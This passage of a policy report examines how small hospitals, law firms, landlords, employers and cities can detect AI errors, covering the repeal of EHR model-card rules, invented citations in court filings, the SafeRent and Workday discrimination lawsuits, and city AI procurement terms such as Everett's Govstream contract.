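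The survey goes only to hospitals, so it leaves out independent clinics, many of which are smaller than any hospital. A clinic testing an AI scribe would have enough cases but would struggle to find time to check them. Showing a serious-error rate below 1% takes about 300 error-free notes, which two doctors who see 40 patients a day between them would produce in eight working days. If it takes ten minutes to compare a note with a recording, checking 300 notes takes 50 hours, which is a lot for a two-doctor clinic. Doctors are supposed to read each note before signing it, but a doctor who skims at the end of a long day may not notice that the scribe has left out a symptom.

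### The disclosure rule that ends in December

A hospital that cannot run its own test can at least read what the developer discloses. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified EHR software to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients' data it was trained on, its known risks, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer will maintain it. People in the field call this kind of disclosure a model card. The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

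Both requirements end on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria and revising seven, including the one on predictive tools (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final version, published on October 28, removes only 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). It still abolishes the model cards.

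ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. It expects the whole package of changes, which covers much more than the cards, to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these predictive tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

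The commenters have the better argument about who reads the cards, because a description of training data is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the model but not to a nurse on a night shift. The sepsis model also shows how little a card can do by itself. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which was correct by Epic's definition of sepsis. A careful reader might have distrusted that figure because the definition relied on billing codes, but would not have learned that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

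Small hospitals probably have more to lose from the repeal than large ones. Of the critical access hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 90% had one from their EHR vendor, and only 36% had one from another company. The rule therefore covered most of the predictive models they bought, though it did much less for scribes because it applied to predictive tools. From December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. A large system can threaten to switch vendors, which a 20-bed hospital can hardly do. But if large customers insist on the cards, vendors could give the same ones to small hospitals at almost no cost.

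### Assurance laboratories, accreditors and rural networks

An assurance laboratory would test medical models for many hospitals, much as NIST tests face recognition algorithms. This would suit a model that is identical everywhere better than it suits Epic's second sepsis model, because each customer trains its own version and there is no single product to certify. A laboratory could still test the untrained model, which neither of the 2026 studies did, and give hospitals a standard definition of sepsis and the code to apply it.

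Accreditors, the bodies that inspect hospitals against professional standards, could ask for proof of local testing. Hospitals that belong to larger systems could mostly supply it. An independent hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year could also produce a report, but its results would have the wide margins of error described above, and an inspector who only checked that the form was complete would miss this. Guidance would do more good if it accepted a well-run pooled test as evidence and asked small hospitals only for the few checks they can do alone, such as counting false alarms and confirming which version of the model they use.

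Support for rural hospitals could pay for the shared staff needed for pooling. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program might help rural and critical access hospitals build the skills to use AI. They also mention the Health AI Partnership, which brings health organisations together to develop good practice. If each hospital hired its own analyst, each analyst would still have too few cases to study. One analyst shared by ten similar hospitals would cost less and have ten times as many cases.

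## Small law firms, landlords and employers

A small firm can harm someone with AI by skipping a check it could easily make. For example, a lawyer might file a chatbot's draft without looking up the cases it cites, although this would take an hour and a legal database. A firm can also cause harm by buying a product with a flaw it cannot see, such as a tenant-screening score that underrates reliable tenants. A landlord alone can do much less to prevent this harm, because the vendor does not reveal how it calculates the score.

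### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, but chatbots sometimes invent decisions that sound real or attribute made-up quotations to genuine ones. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court rulings about filings with these errors. It had 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,352 by April 2026. On October 10, 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. Charlotin has added an average of more than four cases a day since April.

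With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses any fake citation that nobody noticed.

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database in October 2025 to find out which US lawyers were responsible. She looked at 114 cases from June 2023 onwards, read the court orders and looked up the size of each firm involved. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices:

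| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Practices with 25 lawyers or fewer made up 90% of the total. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example because the lawyer had no website, but a few wrong guesses would hardly change that figure.

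Small practices may file most of the country's court documents, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are nine times as careless as large ones. Pfefferkorn says only that small and solo practices dominate the profession, and gives no figure for their share of lawyers or of litigation. If small practices wrote 75% of all filings, their rate of invented citations would be about three times that of everyone else, but if they wrote 90%, the two rates would be almost the same.

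The 90% figure should also be compared with filings, or at least with lawyers who go to court, rather than with the number of firms. A firm of 1,000 lawyers counts once in a list of firms, but it may file more in a week than a solo lawyer does in a year. Small practices probably have a higher rate per filing, since a solo lawyer has no junior colleague to check a draft, but the 90% figure doesn't prove this.

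Large firms make the same mistake. Pfefferkorn's sample includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. More recently, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, submitted a filing with invented citations, according to AI Briefing's *Legal Edition*, a newsletter. The firm had an AI policy, compulsory training and a review procedure, but its lawyers followed none of them in this case. The firm's written rules did not help because nobody enforced them, as with the police in Florence, Kentucky.

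The database also contained 160 US cases in which people without a lawyer submitted invented material, more than the 114 involving lawyers. These people mostly harmed their own cases, and many presumably used a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer.

### Why courts and opponents catch them

A citation is unusually easy to check. It gives a public document's name and location, so anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether the decision exists. Opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in a filing, and they caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors. The judge's staff may also want to read a decision before relying on it. When a citation turns out to be false, the judge often describes the problem in a public order, which Charlotin can find.

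Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for invented citations, but few other AI errors are checked by someone who wants to find them. Nobody at a hospital has an interest in proving that an AI scribe left out a symptom, and a rejected tenant doesn't see how the landlord's other applicants scored. The large number of invented citations therefore partly reflects how well courts detect them, and doesn't show that lawyers misuse AI more than doctors or landlords do.

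Even in court, the errors that come to light are the ones that are easy to detect. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes an AI-drafted agreement between the parties that left out details the judge required, although the two sides had just discussed them. A database search would not have revealed the omission. Someone also has to read a real decision to discover that it doesn't support the argument for which a lawyer cites it.

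Uneven detection may also distort the comparison between large and small firms. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. If a solo lawyer sues a company with a well-staffed legal team, that team will probably check his citations. Two overworked solo lawyers on opposite sides of a custody dispute might both miss a fake citation.

### Cheap checks and professional discipline

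The small police department and the rural hospital had too few cases to measure how often their software was wrong. A lawyer can check every citation a chatbot gives her, so she doesn't need to know its average error rate. If each search takes two minutes, confirming that 20 cited decisions exist takes 40 minutes. Reading them takes much longer, but lawyers already had to do that before chatbots.

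The profession can also enforce the check. A lawyer signs each filing and is responsible for its contents, a judge can fine her, and a state bar can suspend her licence. The threat of these penalties has not been enough so far. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case each, including William Panichi, a family-court lawyer whom courts criticised four times within 30 days. Dozens of cases also came after the American Bar Association's formal warning about generative AI in July 2024. Lawyers' use of AI has presumably grown too, so the rising count doesn't show that warnings had no effect.

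Pfefferkorn suggests that every court require lawyers to declare that they understand AI can make mistakes and have taught their staff about it, and that every state bar make training compulsory. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and then file invented cases anyway. A more direct rule would require lawyers to attach a copy of each decision they cite, or a link to it. This would take a careful lawyer very little effort and would be hard to do for a decision that doesn't exist.

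Discipline puts the whole burden on the user, which is only partly fair. Of the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify the tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but others involved products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, which sell legal research to the profession. Her Stanford colleagues had earlier tested such products, including some that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations, and found invented or false answers in all of them. That test dates from the time of GPT-4, and newer models are much better. But a solo lawyer who trusts a paid specialist tool because its vendor promises real citations makes a more understandable mistake than one who trusts a free chatbot. Discipline also doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, because they have no law licence.

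### How a tenant-screening score works

SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, sells landlords and property managers across the United States a score meant to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, US District Judge Angel Kelley (2023) summarizes how the score works according to two women who sued the company.

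SafeRent's software combines an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, evictions and other records into a score between 200 and 800. It gives more weight to the factors that best predict how tenants behave. The landlord chooses a minimum score and can also set a range of scores for conditional acceptance. SafeRent reports the score with a recommendation to accept, decline or accept conditionally. It doesn't tell the landlord how much each factor counts, and the landlord cannot change the formula.

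The alleged flaw concerned housing vouchers, which are public subsidies for tenants with low incomes. A housing agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord, on average more than 73%, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the women's lawyers, Cohen Milstein. The SafeRent score ignored the voucher, so old credit-card debts could lower an applicant's score even when the landlord was certain to receive most of the rent.

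Relying on credit history also affects racial groups differently. In October 2021, 45.1% of Black consumers had subprime credit scores, compared with 31.5% of Hispanic and 18.3% of white consumers. A landlord who turned away everyone with subprime credit would reject Black applicants about two and a half times as often as white applicants, even without asking about race. The SafeRent score isn't a credit score, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

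A landlord can't easily notice any of this, because he sees whether the tenants he accepted pay their rent but never learns whether the people he rejected would have. If the score wrongly excludes voucher holders, his remaining tenants may still pay reliably, and he will think the score works well. It may work well on average. The plaintiffs accepted that people with higher scores generally make better tenants, but complained that the score left out the most important fact about voucher holders.

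### *Louis v. SafeRent*

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, had a voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. She applied for an apartment in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group, a property manager whose size is unclear. Metropolitan rejected her because her SafeRent score was too low. When she offered references from her landlord and employer, the company told her it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up in a more expensive apartment in an area with more crime.

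Monica Douglas, a 65-year-old Black woman with a voucher, also failed a SafeRent screening. She appealed to a different management company with help from a housing group, and the company let her in. Metropolitan could therefore have treated the score as advice too, since a landlord can read a reference without understanding the scoring formula.

In May 2022 the two women sued SafeRent, and Louis also sued Metropolitan. They relied on the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and on Massachusetts law. Their main claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

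According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent replied that it only scored applicants and left the final decision to landlords. It also argued that the Act did not apply to screening companies. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that the Act's wording clearly covered them, because it forbids making housing "unavailable" because of race and does not limit that ban to landlords.

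In July 2023, Kelley let the housing discrimination claims go ahead and dismissed those under the state's consumer-protection law. She answered SafeRent that landlords had allegedly relied on its score alone, which in effect gave the company the power to decide, according to Orrick's *Tenant screening company subject to FHA* (2023). Her reasoning depended on an unproven allegation, and SafeRent might have shown at trial that many landlords, like the one that admitted Douglas, used their own judgement.

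The parties settled before trial for up to $2.275 million, and Kelley approved the deal in November 2024. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) allots $1.175 million for the rejected applicants and the cost of running the settlement, and up to $1.1 million for the applicants' lawyers. SafeRent denied any wrongdoing.

The required changes probably matter more than the money. For five years SafeRent must not give landlords a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants who use vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The settlement also requires validation of any new scoring model (Pignato, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, 2025). These changes to SafeRent's product affect even landlords who have never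 heard of the lawsuit, which a judgment against Metropolitan would not have done.

Six days before Kelley's ruling, a judge in a neighbouring state had reached a different result in a lawsuit against the same company under its old name. The case centred on Mikhail Arroyo, whom an accident had left severely disabled. After a trial, Judge Vanessa Bryant (2023), in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, found for the company on the Fair Housing Act claim but awarded Arroyo $4,000 under the law on consumer reports. The plaintiffs appealed, and the National Fair Housing Alliance supported them with a brief on when a screening company makes housing unavailable. Neither judge's ruling binds other courts, so a vendor elsewhere could still argue that only its customers are responsible.

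### How applicant-screening software works

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software to manage their staff and, in many cases, to hire them. Someone who clicks on a job advertisement may arrive at a Workday page on the employer's website, where she uploads her CV and sometimes takes a personality test. The Candidate Skills Match feature compares the CV with the job description, Spotlight measures how well the whole application fits the vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for suitable people. The employer decides which features to switch on and how to set them up.

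Such software can disadvantage a group even if its input data doesn't state who belongs to the group. A graduation year indicates an applicant's approximate age, and the name of a college or a postcode may suggest race. If the developer trained the software on past hiring decisions that favoured younger people, it may learn to favour recent graduates.

A single small employer would struggle to detect this. Suppose it receives 100 applications from people over 40 and 100 from younger people, and the software should recommend 30% of each group. Chance alone could produce a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups. A vendor that compared 100,000 applications from each group could detect a gap of half a point.

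The vendor's scale also multiplies any error. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, reports that Workday's systems processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period covered by a lawsuit against it. If a flaw wrongly held back one application in 1,000, it would affect one application every five years, on average, at an employer that receives 200 a year. Across 1.1 billion applications, it would affect 1.1 million.

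That calculation assumes every customer uses the flawed feature, which is far from true. Workday's filings refer to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Its customers are also mostly large, averaging nearly 100,000 applications each (1.1 billion applications across 11,500 customers). The case tests whether a customer's size protects it from a vendor's mistakes, and large employers apparently find it as hard as small ones to see how the product works.

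### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no human had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

US discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Mobley had to explain why it should apply to Workday, a software company. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on its behalf. Mobley argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, and that this made Workday their agent.

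Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that rejecting applicants is a traditional task of employers, and that it makes no difference whether they delegate it to a person or to software. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who plays no part in the decision when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. Workday's software allegedly made the selections itself, recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

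Lin also described a gap that would open if only employers were liable. A vendor could secretly design its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the software without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers, and dismissed Mobley's claim that it had discriminated on purpose. She allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed.

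In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a nationwide group claim of age bias against Workday. Workday had objected that its tools affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. Lin replied that the applicants shared an injury because each had allegedly lost the chance to compete on equal terms (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The legal bar for this step is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

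In the latest filings, dated November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject further class claims about race, sex, age and disability, which it said could involve millions of people. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the great majority of the 15,000, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from employers that had never turned on the AI features.

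The last point could be damaging, because if people fare equally badly with and without the software, the software may not be the cause. But applicants' own reports are a crude measure of this, since most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare how often older and younger people with similar qualifications advance at employers that use the features and at those that don't. Workday says the data exchanged in the lawsuit contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

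Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reported that Workday denies the claims. The age claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to sue over disparate impact, and in March 2026 Workday sought permission to appeal on that point before any trial.

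### When the customer makes the decision

The vendors are partly right, because Metropolitan chose its minimum score and decided to refuse appeals. If vendors alone were liable, a landlord would have no legal reason to do better. Kelley avoided this by letting the claims against Metropolitan proceed as well. Connecticut has taken a similar view of employers. Since October 2026, they can no longer use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's hiring-audit law also puts duties on employers.

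Chang proposes to decide each case by how much the software influences the hiring decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its product rejects people before anyone reads their applications, but not if it supplies a searchable list of candidates. If the product makes recommendations, the answer depends on what recruiters do with them. Where recruiters are free to ignore the recommendations but almost never do, Chang would hold the vendor liable.

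This seems right in principle, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on its customers' habits, which it may not control. Suppose recruiters at one company overrule the software in 40% of cases and those at another in 1%. The vendor would be an agent of the second company but perhaps not of the first, even though both use the same product. The test also partly supports Workday's view that a court must look at employers one by one. But vendors do influence these habits. A vendor that advertises how many hours its product saves recruiters should expect them to stop reading applications.

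Some plaintiffs have avoided the question of whether a software vendor is the employer's agent. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under the federal law on consumer reports, the same kind of law under which Arroyo won his $4,000. Since October 2025 California's rules have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who carries out a traditional hiring function for the employer, including through an automated system.

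### What vendor liability would and would not fix

Liability gives the vendor a reason to test its product, which it can do far more cheaply than its customers can. A landlord with 12 apartments might see a handful of voucher holders in a year, while SafeRent could compare thousands.

The test results may stay secret, however. In June 2026 Law360 reported that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. The privilege exists for a good reason, since companies might not test their software if they feared the results would end up in court. But it also means a small employer can't rely on a lawsuit to find out whether the software it uses is fair.

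Customers may end up paying some of the costs, because vendors and employers already use indemnity clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's legal losses. Chang regards these clauses as a sensible way to share risk through negotiation, and points out that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades without collapsing. But a landlord who buys scores online probably accepts the vendor's standard terms without negotiating. If those terms make him pay for claims that arise from his use of the scores, he bears the loss even though he is less able than the vendor to find flaws in them.

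The agent theory has a further gap for the smallest employers. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers only employers with at least 15 employees, and the age discrimination law covers only those with at least 20. Under the agent theory, a vendor is liable as the agent of an employer that the law covers. If a bakery with eight employees uses biased software to choose a ninth, a rejected applicant therefore probably has no claim under these laws against the bakery or against the vendor as its agent, though the vendor may be liable in some other way.

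## How cities buy AI, and what contracts can require

Cities make most large purchases through procurement, a formal process in which vendors compete for a contract. This lets a city try to set its own terms, whereas a landlord who buys tenant scores online usually has to accept the vendor's. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about AI procurement. All seven cities already used AI products, and five could not build their own.

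### Six steps, and where to ask about errors

A full purchase usually has six steps: planning, solicitation, review and award, contract negotiation, a city council vote (in some cities only), and deployment. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments, gives the example of a city that wants software to find potholes in street-camera footage, which might work in neighbourhoods with newly paved roads but not in others.

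During planning, an employee decides what the software is for. She can already ask who its mistakes would harm, since that depends more on the use than on the vendor.

During solicitation, the city publishes a request for proposals and vendors reply in writing. The city can ask how often the software misses potholes, what footage the vendor tested it on, and whether the results differ between neighbourhoods. Vendors often provide none of this information unless asked. One participant's team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false answers, because accuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

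Employees then score the proposals. In one city, ten evaluators score every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then meet to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A question about errors has little effect on the result unless it carries enough marks. On a scorecard with five criteria, a vendor that refuses to give error rates might get 1 for accuracy and 13 on each of the other four, a total of 53. A rival with good test results could get 12 for accuracy and 10 on each of the others, and lose with 52. A city can prevent this by rejecting any vendor that does not supply its error rates.

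Cities also need someone who can interpret the figures vendors give them. Jennifer (the study uses pseudonyms), who manages privacy for a large city, said she asked vendors for their models' R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions follow real outcomes, but her department did not know what value was good enough.

Contract negotiation can turn a vendor's answers into obligations, but a careless buyer can get stuck with poor terms. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities generally had to sign before they could use a product, and three employees regretted their contract terms once the harm appeared. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that some cities reduced this risk with pilots and short contracts.

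A council vote gives residents a chance to raise the same questions in public. After deployment, the city can count the system's errors on its own streets, but the vendor may not help. Employees who wanted to check a gunshot detection system had to devise their own measures because the vendor didn't share any evaluations or explain how to conduct one.

An ordinary software review covers few of these questions. IT staff check security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems, and tend to assume that the software does what its programmers intended. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program, but a model trained on other cities' roads may fail to recognise local potholes.

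### Seven mostly large cities

The study is small and leans towards big cities. Ten of the 19 employees interviewed worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000. The researchers class cities below 200,000 as small, but most American municipalities have fewer than 5,000 residents. The researchers began recruiting through their own professional contacts and interviewed no vendors or residents. The interviews ended in June 2024, when some cities were handling their first AI purchases, so practice has probably changed since.

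The sample probably makes small places look better prepared than they are. Employees in the smaller cities were less likely to know about guidance and peer networks, and a town without an IT department would presumably be even less prepared.

The researchers conclude that cities usually acquire AI outside the formal process. They base this on what employees told them, not on a count of purchases, and some employees did not know what their city had bought. One believed the city had never bought any AI, but colleagues knew it had.

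### How AI avoids review

Cities let employees buy things below a set price without competitive bids, often on a government purchasing card. Olivia, a procurement director, explained that these thresholds exist to "triage risk" by price, but price is a poor guide to the harm an AI system can do. Slides by Johnson and colleagues list $1,045,843 for Detroit's face recognition software and $50,000 for a Los Angeles tool for predictive policing, which means forecasting where crime will happen or who will be involved. New Orleans paid nothing for its predictive policing software.

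In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to decide where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) explains that Palantir had donated the software, so the arrangement did not need council debate or approval. Council members and other important officials did not know about the arrangement, and civil rights groups could raise the risk of racial bias only after the police had started using the software. New Orleans has more than 350,000 residents and could presumably have found someone to examine the software, but its rules did not require a review.

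A chatbot subscription at $20 a month is a more ordinary case. Adrian, an IT director in a city of more than 500,000, said there was little oversight of technology purchases below a certain sum, and that IT staff might not know about them. The study gives the sum only as "$x0,000", so it is at least $10,000. At $240 a year each, subscriptions for 41 employees would total $9,840, and the city would still have no reason to seek bids. If one of those employees used the chatbot to summarise applications for housing aid, and a summary left out an important sentence, a family could be left without a home.

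This kind of buying is not rare. The chief data officer of a medium-sized city told the researchers, "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards."

Each way of acquiring AI leaves a different chance to ask about errors:

| Route | Competing bids | Terms | Remaining chance to ask about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solicitation | Yes | Negotiated | At every step |
| Piggyback contract | Only for the first buyer | Usually the first buyer's | Before joining |
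| Purchasing card or free tool | No | The vendor's terms of use | Only if the city reviews all tools |
| Donation | No | Varies by city | Only if the city reviews gifts |
| New AI feature in old software | No | The existing contract | When the city notices the feature |

A piggyback contract lets a government buy a product on terms that another government has already agreed with the vendor. This saves months of work, and the first buyer may have asked good questions, but it may have wanted the product for a less risky use.

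New AI features are difficult to deal with when they are added to software a city already depends on. One city stopped paying for Zoom, the video-call service, because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Employees elsewhere could not switch off AI features in office software that their city needed every day.

Cities can also acquire AI as part of a service they buy. In Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions*, Emily Royall, who used to lead San Antonio's work on emerging technology, imagines a city that hires a planning firm to help decide which streets to repair. The firm hires another company, which uses AI to grade the streets, and the results put the richest neighbourhoods first. The city cannot easily find out why, because it has no contract with the grading company.

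### The GovAI fact sheet and how vendors fill it in

San José founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to write documents that any government can copy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now has more than 600 public-sector members. The coalition's questionnaire for vendors, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, has spread beyond San José. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* uses the same questions about test data, and the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes a fact sheet in its solicitation phase.

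On the form, a vendor describes the data and conditions it used to test the system, how it measures performance, and its current results. It also describes any biases and the conditions in which the system does badly. For example, a police chief could learn from these answers whether a vendor had tested its face-matching software on camera stills.

The vendor also states whether anyone outside the company has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency may read the study. Another question is whether a customer can stay on the current model when a new one comes out, which matters to a city that has just finished testing a product.

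There is no pass mark, and vendors often leave out the results. Of the 39 completed fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues examined, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Some of the others gave figures like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which mean little without a description of the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products on the same cases.

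Vendors were better at explaining what their products were for. On a three-point scale, 16 of the 39 fact sheets got the top score for describing intended uses and limits. Several vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A city manager might want to know that, but the figure doesn't measure mistakes in the reports.

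The coalition publishes completed fact sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors have a reason to treat them as advertisements. Vendors also worry that competitors will read the fact sheets, or will use public-records laws to obtain whatever vendors tell a city. Some vendors cannot answer the questions on training data because they built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and do not know what data it was trained on.

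Buyers don't always want the technical detail either. A finance specialist from the smallest jurisdiction in the study, a city of at least 20,000 people, said "I don't care about the programming" and wanted to know whether the technology solved the problem. That is a fair priority for someone with many other things to buy, but a tool that works for most residents may still fail a few of them badly.

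Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the fact sheet to start a conversation and relying on tests, pilots or audits for evidence. Their advice fits the results. A blank answer on performance is nearly useless unless the city refuses to continue until it gets a number.

### A signed contract, clause by clause

The coalition also offers a model Vendor Agreement that cities can attach to their contracts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it requires a vendor to keep its fact sheet accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias effectively. Johnson and colleagues add that the vendor must have a plan for AI incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance.

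Everett, a city of about 110,000 people in Washington State, has signed terms that address many of the same issues. Its two-year contract with Govstream, a software company, is worth $460,000 and dates from July 2026.

The performance clause in the City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires Govstream to provide a way to monitor accuracy, including the rates of false positives and false negatives (cases the system misses). This is more than most of the 39 fact sheets offered. But the clause sets no maximum error rate, so Govstream would meet this duty even if its software were wrong 20% of the time, as long as Everett could monitor the error rate.

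The bias clause requires Govstream to supply evidence that it manages bias "effectively" in the setting where Everett uses the product, but doesn't say how to measure this. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) suggests firmer terms for riskier systems used in criminal justice, including independent validation of the vendor's claims and a pilot with stated criteria for success. A city could use such criteria to limit errors before it commits to the full price.

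Other clauses require that city staff be able to override the software, and that Govstream monitor for violations of the requirements and report them promptly. Everett may audit the company's work and documents at no additional cost, and Govstream must keep its records for at least seven years. To benefit from the audit right, Everett would need an employee or consultant who could recognize problems in the records, and a smaller town might never use such a right.

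The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* define an AI incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near-harm, such as false information or harmful bias. If Everett asks, Govstream must investigate and report its findings. The city can also order the company to stop using an AI feature immediately. In more serious cases, Govstream then has 30 days to fix the feature, replace it with a non-AI alternative, or admit that it is unsuitable. These powers are probably the most useful part of the contract for residents, because they can end a harm without anyone first proving in court what caused it. They still depend on a resident complaining or someone noticing the problem.

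Finally, Govstream must indemnify the city if outsiders sue over matters such as a breach of these terms or the company's acts and omissions. Indemnity gives a vendor a financial reason to be careful, but it protects the city only if the vendor has enough money or insurance to pay. Eight of the nine vendor representatives Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with 50 or fewer people. A large verdict could bankrupt a company of that size and leave the city to pay.

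### Which terms cities get

All seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study already had standard technology contracts with clauses on issues such as data security and data ownership, but terms on AI errors were newer. Three of the cities had changed their purchasing for AI, and most planned to use parts of the GovAI templates rather than adopt them whole. Employees took language on incident response, fixing failures, monitoring and audits. Indemnity was already a subject of negotiation, and one official asked vendors whether they would pay if someone sued the city for bias.

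Vendors often refused cities' requests, including requests to complete fact sheets, keep city data out of training sets, and let cities opt out of new AI features. Three employees asked for accuracy figures broken down by group, such as race or sex, but did not get them. All three worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, so even large cities can lack bargaining power.

A small city is still in a worse position, partly because negotiation costs the vendor about the same whatever the size of the sale. If reviewing a city's special terms takes a lawyer ten hours at $300 an hour, the $3,000 cost is less than 1% of a contract like Everett's but 60% of a $5,000 contract with a small town. A sensible vendor would offer the town only its standard terms.

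It also matters whether a city's reviewers can refuse a purchase. Rebecca, an IT director in a medium-sized city, asked a vendor for basic performance information, and the vendor said it was "proprietary". The city's policy made AI review compulsory, and Rebecca refused the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could object but not refuse, and those cities went ahead with many products that failed their standards. A small town can give its reviewer the power to refuse without any vendor's agreement.

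### Ways round weak bargaining power

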